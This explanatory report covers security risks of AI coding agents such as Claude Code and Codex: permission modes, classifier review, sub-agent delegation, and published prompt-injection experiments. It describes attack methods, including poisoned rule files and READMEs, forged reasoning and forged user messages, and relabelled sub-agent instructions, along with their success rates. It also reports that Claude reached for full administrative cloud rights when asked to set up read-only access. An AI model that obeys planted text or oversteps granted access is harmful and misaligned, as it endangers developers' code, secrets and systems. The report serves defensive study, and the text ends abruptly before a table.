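# Security risks of AI coding agents that run commands and delegate to sub-agents

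## How coding agents run commands and hand work to sub-agents

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works through it in many small steps, often on the developer's own machine. Two leading products are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each one part of the job.

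Coding agents pose a security risk because they read text that strangers wrote, such as public code, documentation, web pages and bug reports, and act with the access of the developer who started them. That access often extends to private code, passwords and company servers. A stranger's text may steer an agent into misusing it, and an agent can also misuse it by misjudging what its user wanted. In *Codex サンドボックスの内部*, an engineering article on OpenAI's Japanese site, Bolin (2026) writes that running commands on the user's computer is among the things Codex does most often, and that doing so carries risk.

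### One harmless session

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the structure of a Codex conversation with the example of a developer who opens a project and asks the agent to run its tests.

The harness, the program around the model, first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next step. The context opens with the vendor's instructions, which in Codex describe the model as a coding agent that shares a workspace with the user. Next, the harness usually adds an instruction file that the project's authors keep with their code (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex). The developer's request follows.

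The model answers with text that contains a remark to the developer and a structured request to use a tool, in this case to run the shell command `npm test`. A shell command is an instruction that the operating system carries out. The model cannot carry it out itself, so nothing has happened on the machine yet.

Next, the harness checks the command against the permission settings. It may run the command at once, refuse it, show the user an approval prompt (a request to allow the action), or pass the decision to a second model. If the command is allowed, the operating system runs it, normally with all the rights of the logged-in user. `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines under that name, so the command itself gives little idea of how much of the developer's authority it will use. Unless a sandbox restricts it, the script can read any file and contact any server that the developer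 can. A sandbox is a set of limits on the files, network and processes a command can reach, enforced by the operating system, a container or a virtual machine.

The harness then copies the command's output into the context and calls the model again. In the example, a test has failed, so the model looks for the cause. It may open files, search the web for the error message, propose an edit and rerun the tests, with a permission check before each step. The loop ends when the model gives an answer without requesting another tool.

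Outside text enters this loop at several points. The project's instruction file is outside text if the developer downloaded the project from somebody else. Test output also counts, because the code under test and its libraries can print anything, as does every source file and web page the model opens afterwards. After twenty minutes of work on a one-sentence request, most of the context may be text the developer has never read.

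### Message types and the weight a model gives them

A language model receives its context as one long sequence. The harness labels each piece with a message type to keep the developer's request separate from, for example, a line of test output, and special markers in the sequence separate the types. System messages hold the vendor's or operator's standing instructions, and user messages hold the user's requests. Model output is what the model wrote earlier, including tool calls, and tool output is the result of those calls. Vendors' APIs differ in the details. OpenAI's have a "developer" message in addition to the system message, and Anthropic's puts tool results in marked blocks inside user messages.

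He and colleagues reduce the variants to three levels of authority:

tool < user < system-effective

The top level, "system-effective", includes system messages, developer messages and the prompts that people write for custom sub-agents. Text at this level can constrain an ordinary user request but may not be able to override the vendor's core prompt. The scheme does not assign a level to the model's own output.

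A text's level depends on how it enters the agent. If the model opens a README file with a file-reading tool, the content arrives at tool level. If the harness automatically loads an instruction file, similar content arrives at user or system-effective level. P(c) is the level at which a piece of text c first enters the agent, and H(c, t) is the level the harness gives it when building the context at step t. P(c) is fixed, but H(c, t) can change because the harness builds a new context for every model call.

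Vendors train their models to respect this order because otherwise a model could not distinguish a user's request from a sentence in a downloaded file. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, ranks instructions from root through system and developer down to user. By default, tool output has no authority to give instructions. According to He and colleagues, Anthropic's scheme for Claude is similar but explicitly less strict. Models also learn to follow system messages from ordinary training data, even where nobody set out to teach this, because much of the data consists of labelled conversations in which the model nearly always follows the system message.

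The instruction hierarchy is a learned tendency to follow system and user messages and to treat tool output as information. An operating system enforces a file permission the same way on every read, but whether a model follows the hierarchy can depend on how the text is worded. Only tests can establish how often it fails.

### Prompt injection and two kinds of privilege escalation

In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions that an outsider has put in material it reads. In the session above, these could be in a source file or in the test output. The harness correctly gives the text a low-authority label, and the attack works when the model follows the text anyway. In a related attack, role confusion, the outsider's text imitates a more authoritative message type, and the model treats it as that type despite the harness's correct label.

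Privilege escalation means gaining more authority than anyone granted, and the term has two senses for coding agents. In the older sense, from computer security, the authority is over a machine or a service. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own use. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude, with no outsider involved, tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A second model that was checking Claude's actions stopped it.

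In the newer sense, which He and colleagues call instruction privilege escalation, the authority is over what a model will obey. In the notation above, it occurs when H(c, t) is higher than P(c). The harness rebuilds the context and loses a sentence's provenance, the record of who it came from, so a sentence that arrived as tool output reappears as a user message or as part of a system prompt. A model that receives the relabelled sentence can follow the hierarchy correctly and still do what a stranger wanted. Both kinds of escalation may occur in one incident, since an agent that obeys the wrong person may go on to acquire rights over a computer. They need different remedies, because narrower account rights limit what an agent can do to a machine but don't restore lost provenance.

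### Who approves a command

Products settle in four broad ways whether a command may run. The harness can ask the user each time, consult a list of commands that the user approved in advance, put the question to a second model, or skip the question altogether. A sandbox is a separate control. It decides what a command can reach once it runs, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the two as layers that work together. The same test command fares differently from mode to mode:

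| Product and mode | Who decides | What happens to `npm test` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | The user | Approval prompt, unless a rule allows it |
| Claude Code, auto (default) | A second model | Automatic review, unless a narrow rule allows it |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Nobody | Runs at once, unless a rule forbids it |
| Codex, Ask for approval (default) | The user, at the sandbox boundary | Runs in the sandbox without a prompt |
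| Codex, Approve for me | A second model, at the sandbox boundary | Runs in the sandbox without a prompt |
| Codex, Full access | Nobody | Runs at once with no sandbox |

Claude Code originally asked for approval each time, and in March 2026 its default settings still required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The current Manual mode, as Anthropic documents it, asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests, but lets the model read project files and run read-only commands without asking. A known weakness of frequent prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% does not by itself measure carelessness.

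Lists of approved commands reduce the number of prompts. A Claude Code user can write a rule that allows `npm test` and nothing else. Deny rules block commands in every mode, including full access. For unattended jobs, the dontAsk mode refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt. The protection depends on how broad the rules are, and many are very broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands as of June 2026. The company puts those who allowed any command at 5%, and those who allowed an interpreter such as Python at another 43%. Allowing an interpreter is almost as permissive as allowing any command, because an interpreter will run any program the model writes.

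Automatic permission review uses a second model, instead of the user, to approve or block actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness first applies the user's rules, ignoring any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. It then allows read-only actions and ordinary edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else, especially shell commands, to a classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running freshly downloaded code, sending sensitive data to outside addresses and deploying to production. It lets the agent install dependencies that the project declares and push changes to the project's own repository, provided the content breaks no other rule. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session returns to asking the user for approval.

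The classifier's decisions depend on its input as well as its rules. When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier gets the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md and the tool calls other than simple lookups. It gets no tool output, so hostile text in a file or web page cannot reach it directly. The user's messages can make the review stricter or looser. If the user has said not to push, the classifier blocks pushes. If the user approves a blocked action and names its specifics, that can clear the block. However, a restriction can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold. The scheme also depends on text labelled as the user's actually coming from the user.

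Codex, by contrast, uses its second model only at the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes this reviewer, Auto-review, which takes over from the user when, for example, a command needs the network. Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no extra review. Under the policy that OpenAI described in May 2026, low-risk and medium-risk requests could go ahead where the rules allowed, high-risk ones needed sufficient authorization from the user, and critical ones always failed. In the versions that He and colleagues examined, the Codex reviewer can open files, such as the script behind the test command, before it decides, while the Claude Code reviewer has to judge the command from the transcript alone.

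Full-access modes let the agent run commands without asking for approval. Claude Code's version, bypassPermissions, still applies deny rules and by default holds back a few drastic actions, such as deleting the home directory. Codex's version also turns off the sandbox. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions.

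The two products' defaults have diverged during 2026. In August, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode on its individual and team plans. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, on every plan and provider. Unattended runs have had a stricter default, Manual mode, since version 2.1.302. Nobody is there to answer a prompt during these runs, so an action that needs approval fails unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

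Codex starts in "Ask for approval" mode, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page, as of September 2026. In this mode, it can read and edit files and run routine local commands in the workspace, but it asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. As of May, its web search used an index of stored results by default instead of live pages, which reduces but does not eliminate exposure to hostile text. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed an undocumented setting, popular in scripts, that ran commands in the sandbox without prompts. OpenAI has also retired the "untrusted" policy, under which Codex asked before running any command except known-safe reads.

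Under both defaults, the tests in the example run without a person approving them. Claude Code runs them because a model has classified the command as acceptable, and its sandbox for shell commands is a separate setting. Codex runs them without that check because the operating system confines the command.

### Handing work to sub-agents

If the failed test is hard to explain, the main agent, which talks to the user, may start one sub-agent to read the code around the failure, another to go through recent changes and a third to check a library's documentation. Each sub-agent keeps its search results and logs in its own context, so the main agent's context stays short. By March 2026 most of the well-known products offered sub-agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, listed documentation for seven, including Cursor, Gemini CLI and Visual Studio Code.

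An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts without the conversation so far. According to Anthropic, its context includes its own system prompt, a task description written by the main agent and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's state. If the user said earlier to leave the payment code alone, that instruction reaches the sub-agent only if the main agent passes it on or an instruction file repeats it. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the entire conversation. In current versions, Claude can start a fork unprompted. Developers can also define custom sub-agents in files, which teams may keep in the project's repository. The body of each file becomes that sub-agent's system prompt.

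The sub-agent receives its task description as a user message, even though a model wrote it. He et al. based their experiments on this mismatch.

The user does not always decide whether an agent delegates. Claude decides for itself, based on the request and short descriptions of the available sub-agents. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI had widened the rule for versions that run on the user's machine, which also delegate when an applicable AGENTS.md file or skill (a reusable set of instructions) calls for it. Text stored in a repository can therefore trigger delegation.

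A Claude Code sub-agent inherits the main agent's tools, except for a few, such as the one for asking the user questions. Most sub-agents run in the background, where they have fewer tools but still have the shell, file editing, web access and every external tool server the user has connected. A sub-agent's definition can limit its tools, for instance to reading and searching only.

A sub-agent's permissions depend on the main conversation's mode. If the main conversation is in auto mode, bypassPermissions or acceptEdits (which approves edits and simple file commands inside the project), the sub-agent runs in the same mode, whatever its definition specifies. If the main conversation is in Manual mode, the sub-agent's definition can select acceptEdits or auto mode, so a sub-agent can have somewhat more freedom than the agent that started it. Since version 2.1.267, the definition cannot select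 bypassPermissions. When a background sub-agent needs approval, the prompt appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name on it. If the user grants lasting permission, it applies to the whole session, including the main agent.

Codex sub-agents inherit the session's sandbox policy and permission mode. The harness also reapplies any choices the user made during the session, including full access, and these override the defaults in a custom agent's file. Developers can still define an agent as read-only. In an unattended run, an action that needs new approval fails, and the main agent receives the error.

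Several sub-agents can work at once. By default, Claude Code refuses to start another when 20 are running, and it lets sub-agents start their own, up to three layers deep. It doesn't limit the total number started in a session. In June 2026, OpenAI's Codex defaulted to six open agents and a single layer, but by September OpenAI no longer published a fixed number. OpenAI advises developers to start with parallel jobs that mostly read, because several agents editing the same code can interfere with each other's work.

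In auto mode, the Claude Code classifier checks the task description before a sub-agent starts, each action the sub-agent takes, following the usual order of checks, and the finished work together with the report. Agents can also message one another while they work, but these messages don't count as the user's approval of a pending prompt and can't change a sub-agent's permission settings.

The main agent receives little of what a sub-agent read. In Claude Code, tool calls and their results stay in the sub-agent's context, and Anthropic specifies that only the sub-agent's final message returns. Codex waits for all the requested results, then returns a combined summary. A summary can still contain text from a file or web page that nobody reviewed, so Claude Code scans each report before the main agent gets it. The scan neutralizes passages that imitate the harness's own messages and adds a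 warning line when a report mentions certain permission settings. The harness also adds a header stating that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. The scan does not judge whether a passage is malicious. If the auto-mode classifier finds something wrong with the report, the main agent still receives it, with a security warning at the top.

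## What the design alone implies about risk

Nothing guarantees that a coding agent's model will obey only its user, so an outsider who gets text into the agent's input may be able to use any permission the agent has.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a safer harness that trusts only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the worst case is whatever would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

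This reasoning shows the most harm an attack could do, but not how often harm will occur. Actual losses also depend on how often attackers plant text where agents will read it, and on how often models follow it. Both rates can only be found by measurement. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites attack success rates from 0.5% to 43% in other researchers' tests. Designers of defences often leave these rates out of their analysis. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent harness from Amazon, assumes that the attack succeeds and examines what the model can do next. That is a sensible basis for deciding what an agent may access, but it does not predict how many agents attackers will take over.

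### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that one party tricks into misusing another's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

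Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, tokens that each identify a resource and authorize its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having one.

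*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the compiler example to coding agents. The agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whatever outside document or tool description it last retrieved. The comparison is a good one, but the agent is harder to repair. The compiler's code is fixed, so its programmers can tie each capability to one purpose, whereas a model chooses at every step which tool to use and for what purpose, and outside text can influence that choice. Capabilities limit what a misled agent can reach, but it can still do damage within those limits, as Eisenach and colleagues accept.

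David C reaches a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text separately from the command, so the database never interprets it as one. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the consequences of an injection.

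David C recommends that a model processing someone's text have only that person's privileges. If developers applied this rule strictly, a coding agent that opened a public bug report would keep only an anonymous visitor's privileges and could not then fix the bug in a private repository. Developers would have to relax the rule or have a different agent read the report.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

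For the theft of data, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a more specific condition. An agent is open to it when it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker can get an agent to leak private data if the agent can read untrusted text, access the data, and send it out. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this attack. Willison's example is a GitHub connector for agents that had all three in a single tool. It could read bug reports that anyone could file, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that could expose what it had read.

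The third item is easy to underestimate because any web request can carry data out, even one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. A coding agent typically works beside private code, reads packages written by strangers and has a shell that can reach the network unless a sandbox prevents it. An ordinary session can therefore meet the whole condition even if the developer hasn't combined any unusual tools. By default, Codex asks before it uses the internet, which is a control on the third item.

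The condition covers only theft. An agent with no way to send anything out can still delete files, or add a flaw to code that the developer later publishes. Willison also doubts that filters can make the combination safe, because attackers can word an instruction in endless ways. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

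### Why checking one action at a time is not enough

Suppose a company allows an agent to read confidential documents and to email outsiders. Each permission is reasonable for some jobs, but together they let the agent email a confidential document to an outsider without either request breaking a rule. Muruaga uses this example to argue that no system that judges each request separately can be sufficient, because the harm comes from the sequence of requests. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) makes the same point about a database read followed by an outside message. A list of approved commands does nothing to close this gap. Claude Code's automatic permission review closes it only partly, because the reviewing model receives earlier tool calls but not simple lookups.

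Muruaga's remedy is to keep a record of the session and a list of pairs of actions that must not both occur in it. For example, once the agent has read a confidential document, the gateway that runs its tool calls blocks it from sending outside email. If every forbidden outcome requires both actions in a listed pair, no sequence of permitted actions can produce one, because the gateway blocks the second action.

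The proof is simple, but writing the list is hard. In one benchmark, the complete list stopped every attempt at data theft, but 39.9% got through after Muruaga removed one pair. The method also does not detect when an action the agent has permission to take is harmful on its own, and its record covers only the current session.

Shell commands are also hard for the gateway to classify. It sorts actions by type, but a command such as `npm test` has no fixed type because it can run any script. Muruaga's live tests used tools for office work, banking, travel and Slack, where a call usually does one identifiable thing. Even with these tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed its user's task less often when the restrictions were in place, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve some refused actions and by 13.9 points otherwise.

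Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that defenses against prompt injection will inevitably block some legitimate requests or let some attacks through. They describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on that statement if it is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false. A fixed rule must either ignore such statements and block refunds that were really approved, or accept them and let forged approvals through.

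The argument is informal and depends on the agent having no evidence when it decides. An agent that could look up the approval in the company's records would avoid the dilemma. That solution is harder to apply to another of the paper's examples, in which a message urges the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting and may leave. There may be no record that shows whether this is true, and if it is, the user would want the agent to confirm.

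### Copied rights and narrowed rights

Delegation gives outside text another way to control what an agent does. As He and colleagues describe, text from a repository file can reach a sub-agent as a user-level instruction, and the sub-agent then acts with whatever rights it holds. The damage depends partly on whether the sub-agent received a copy of the main agent's rights or a smaller set.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated both arrangements in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. They work for VotalAI, which sells software for controlling agents. An attacker who controlled a sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions when the main agent passed on its own broad credential, but only 1.5 on average when each handover narrowed the rights to the task. The gap follows from how they set up the simulation, so it does not measure any product. It illustrates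 that copied rights become more dangerous as a company connects more systems, while the reach of narrowed rights depends only on the task. Dantuluri and Sundi also found that three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do not narrow rights at a handover by default. Claude Code and Codex are also closer to copying, because their sub-agents inherit most of what the main agent has.

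A minimum requirement for safe delegation is that authority never grows along the chain. In Muruaga's scheme, software outside the model computes a sub-agent's rights as the intersection of the main agent's rights and those that the sub-agent's role calls for:

rights(sub-agent) = rights(main agent) ∩ rights(role)

Prohibitions work the other way. The sub-agent takes on all of the main agent's forbidden combinations as well as any that belong to its own role. For a small example, take a developer who can deploy software but does not give that right to the main agent:

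| | Rights the role calls for | Rights received |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | (starting point) | read code, edit code, run tests, use network, deploy |
| Main agent | read code, edit code, run tests, use network | read code, edit code, run tests, use network |
| Testing sub-agent | read code, run tests, deploy | read code, run tests |

A sub-agent gets only the rights that its role calls for and that the agent delegating to it also has. The testing sub-agent's role calls for deployment, and the developer could deploy, but the sub-agent cannot because the main agent lacks that right. If the sub-agent had instead copied the main agent's rights, it could also have edited code and used the network. However long the chain becomes, no sub-agent can gain a right that the agent above it lacks.

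If every agent in a chain has the same rights as the one before it, authority never grows, so the chain meets the requirement without protecting anything. The protection comes from small roles, which somebody has to define. Even agents with narrow rights can be risky in combination. One sub-agent may be able to read confidential files and another to send email, so together they could email those files out. Muruaga's session record therefore has to cover the whole chain. The gateway must also handle requests one at a time, because two simultaneous requests could each pass before it had recorded the other.

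Eisenach and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that in L3M, a new agent's rights never exceed those of the agent that started it. L3M refuses a request for more rights instead of trimming it. The guarantee for a whole tree of agents is looser, since it allows for each agent's own code branches and mail and does not cover rights that a person adds later. The proof also does not cover unsandboxed shells, which limits how far it applies to coding agents that have one.

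Claude Code departs from the principle when a sub-agent runs in auto mode under a main agent in Manual mode. The sub-agent gets no extra tools, but it needs the user's approval less often than the main agent does.

### Tracing a right to a person

A company may also want to know who gave a sub-agent its authority. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a design from Huawei that lets an agent use a resource only if a person has the right to use it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the relevant scope, such as a department. The paper proves that the system gives agents access under no other circumstances. A delegation can have an expiry time or a limit on how many times agents may pass it on, and when it lapses, any access that depended on it ends.

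Tracing delegated authority does not by itself limit it. Muruaga points out that an existing standard for exchanging access tokens can record who acted for whom without reducing the rights at each step. A complete record also shows only where the authority came from. If a hostile file causes the main agent to start a sub-agent, the record still correctly traces the sub-agent's authority to the developer, even though the developer never wanted the job done.

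### How delegation can reduce exposure

There is also a good theoretical case that delegation improves security. An agent that does a whole job alone needs permissions for every part of it and holds them all while reading untrusted text. If several agents share the job, each can read only some of the text and hold only some of the permissions.

Ibrahim and Li give the example of a coding assistant in which a planning agent lets one sub-agent read design documents and another change the repository. A document that contains an instruction to push code may mislead the first sub-agent, but that sub-agent does not have permission to push. The attack could still succeed if the first sub-agent's report led the planner to give the job to the second.

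Eisenach and colleagues describe a way to narrow that remaining path. In their design, an agent that sorts bug reports never opens web pages itself. A small program fetches a page and gives it to a new sub-agent that has no access to the project or the network. The program also gives the sub-agent one question, such as whether the page reports a fault in a particular component. It accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". A hostile page that takes over the sub-agent completely can make the answer wrong, but it cannot pass on a new instruction. It can only influence which of the three words comes back, which is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.

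The same idea can protect secrets. In another of their designs, a private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access, while a researcher can search the web but cannot see the code. They communicate only by messages. Let S be the source code, M all the messages from the private agent, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z what is already public. If the researcher learns about the code only through the messages, and these have a fixed total length of k bytes, then

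I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

Here I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and H is the information in the messages. However many pages the researcher requests, it cannot leak more about the code than the messages contained. With 200 bytes of messages, the limit is 1,600 bits. That is a tiny part of most codebases but enough for six 256-bit encryption keys, so the private agent should not have access to keys either. The bound fails if the agents can signal in other ways, such as through shared files or the timing of messages. L3M also does not yet enforce the limit on message length.

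Ordinary sub-agents in Claude Code have the separate context that these designs rely on, but by default they don't have the narrow permissions or the fixed set of answers. Restricting a sub-agent to reading and searching stops it from changing files. But if it can read private files and also access the web, it can still meet all three parts of Willison's condition by itself, because a request for a web page can carry data out.

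## Experiments on prompt injection of a single agent

Published experiments on single coding agents report attack success rates from zero to 84%. Better models explain only part of that spread, because researchers also planted the malicious instructions in different places, asked for different kinds of harm and counted success differently.

### AIShellJack, 2025

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested two products with AIShellJack, an automated framework that plants instructions and records what the agent runs. They used 314 Linux tests from Atomic Red Team, an open library of commands that companies use to check their security monitoring. The tests cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Some only gather information, such as a machine's settings, while others create user accounts or search for passwords.

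The researchers rewrote each test as a neutral description and used a fixed template to insert it into a coding rule file. Developers download such files to give an agent conventions to follow, and the editor passes the files to the model. A script then opened one of five public projects, asked the agent to reorganize the code according to the rule file, and logged the agent's commands for up to three minutes.

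The products were Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. Both ran commands without approval prompts, and each test ran once. With Cursor's Auto mode, which picks the model itself, the attack succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, Liu and colleagues also compared named models:

| Product | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
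| Cursor | Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Both named models resisted more often in Copilot than in Cursor, so the harness evidently affects resistance. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than 30 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had no access to either product's internal logs and did not identify the cause.

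A test counted as a success if the agent ran a command resembling the expected one, even if the attack did not finish. The scoring program recorded a success if at least 20% of the expected command's parts appeared in what the agent ran, or if at least one matching part was more than routine setup. Because this rule is lenient, two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand. They found that the program had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, and that the agent had fully carried out the intended action in 89.6% of the successes. If that share held for the tests with the highest success rate, the agent completed the action in about 75% of them.

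Not every completed action was damaging. In Cursor's Auto mode, tests that gathered information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, while tests that sent data out succeeded 55.6%, the lowest rate of the 11 categories. The overall success rate would therefore have been lower if more of the tests had involved data theft.

The attacks' success also depended heavily on the wording of the template around the planted instruction. Liu and colleagues took 20 of the tests and first varied the developer's request, which made little difference, with between 15 and 19 attacks succeeding. When they varied the template, two versions succeeded 17 and 19 times, but two others succeeded once and not at all, so testing only the weakest template would have made Cursor look safe.

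Blocking the terminal would not have removed the risk, because the agent could still write harmful code to a file that a developer might later run. In a separate run on one project, it did so in 277 of 314 attempts. This count is based on the code the agent wrote and does not measure its effects.

These results are out of date. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) repeats the range of 41% to 84%, but the product versions and models are still those of 2025.

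### The Nanjing baseline, 2026

In August 2026, He and colleagues, most of them at Nanjing University, tested three known attacks on six newer products. Each agent had to set up and start a small to-do application whose README file contained an instruction to run a harmful script. The attacks had 13 objectives, including stealing a service key, deleting a database and opening the machine to remote control. Each attack had up to ten attempts. These tests were the baseline for the team's attacks through sub-agents, which achieved every objective on all six products.

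One attack, modelled on an earlier test set called MCPTox, presented the script as a necessary part of the job. CoT Forgery imitated the model's own reasoning, and ChatInject imitated the format of a user message. With approval checks off, they reached the following numbers of objectives out of 13:

| Product and model | MCPTox style | CoT Forgery | ChatInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.210, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
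| Codex 0.138.0, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi 0.36.0, Kimi 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen Code 0.21.4, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode 1.18.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer automatic permission review. With it on, no attack reached any objective on those three.

Imitating a more authoritative source did not help the attacker. Models often recognized the forgery, and on Gemini CLI both forgeries did worse than the plain instruction. He et al. write that every model rejected the forged reasoning, but this seems inconsistent with the four objectives that the forged reasoning achieved on Gemini CLI.

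Ten failures leave a good deal of room for an attack that works occasionally. When an attack fails in all n attempts, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion, is

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For a single objective with ten attempts, the limit is 28%. Pooling ten attempts at each of 13 objectives lowers it to 2.9%, but only if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. Even then, the limit applies to one published attack, which vendors may have trained their models to resist.

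He and colleagues also left the harmful code as readable Python to test whether a model would follow a visibly harmful instruction. Many attacks failed because the model read the script and identified what it did. Real attackers have no reason to leave their code readable. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, from mid-2026, describes a demonstration in which Claude Code and Codex ran a disguised harmful program while reviewing the security of a third-party library. The models included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had both scored zero in the Nanjing baseline, and the Codex version, 0.142.4, was newer than the one He and colleagues tested. Automatic permission review was on in both products. The zero scores are good evidence that these agents refuse openly harmful requests in a README, but they don't show that the agents are immune to prompt injection.

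### Why 84% and zero are not comparable

The designs of the two studies do not allow us to conclude that attacks that usually worked in 2025 had stopped working on the best products a year later.

| | Liu and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and three others |
| Place of the instruction | Rule file that the editor loads | README that the agent opens |
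| What it asked for | 314 actions, some harmless by themselves | 13 harmful outcomes |
| Harmful intent | Hidden by neutral descriptions | Visible in the script |
| Attempts | One per test | Up to ten per attack |
| Success | A matching command ran | The attack reached its objective |

The most important difference is probably where the instruction appears. Liu and colleagues describe rule files as system-level instructions, and developers install them for the agent to obey. An agent that follows a poisoned rule file may therefore be respecting the instruction hierarchy, while one that obeys a README is breaking it, because a README is only tool output.

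The number of attempts has the opposite effect. If an attack has probability p of working each time, its chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 89% when p = 20%. He and colleagues' way of counting therefore raised the measured success rate of attacks, while their choice of visible code and serious harms lowered it. No product appears in both studies, so these effects can't be separated from improvements in the models.

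### Attacks on live GitHub automation

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it tested several models against the same attacks in the same harness. It studied agents that run without a developer present. A GitHub project can start an agent automatically whenever somebody proposes a code change or comments on a bug report, and the agent then reviews the change or answers the report. The agent reads a stranger's text while holding an access token for the project. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent for this purpose, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's. These counts do not show how many projects have vulnerable settings.

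For each run, the GitInject software created a temporary GitHub project, installed a real workflow, submitted the attack as an outsider would and inspected the result. The researchers tried 11 named attacks on workflows for the coding agents Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow they ran, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Ten of the 11 attacks worked in at least one combination, and the one that never worked tried to steal an access token through the text of a bug report. They ran each combination five times with each model tested on it, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result.

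The attacks took two routes. Some put the instruction in the text of a proposed change or bug report, which the workflow passes to the model as part of the user's request. Others included an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in the proposed change itself. The harness loaded that file as if the project's owners had written it, although nobody had accepted the change. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded by each route, leaving out those that only ran up costs:

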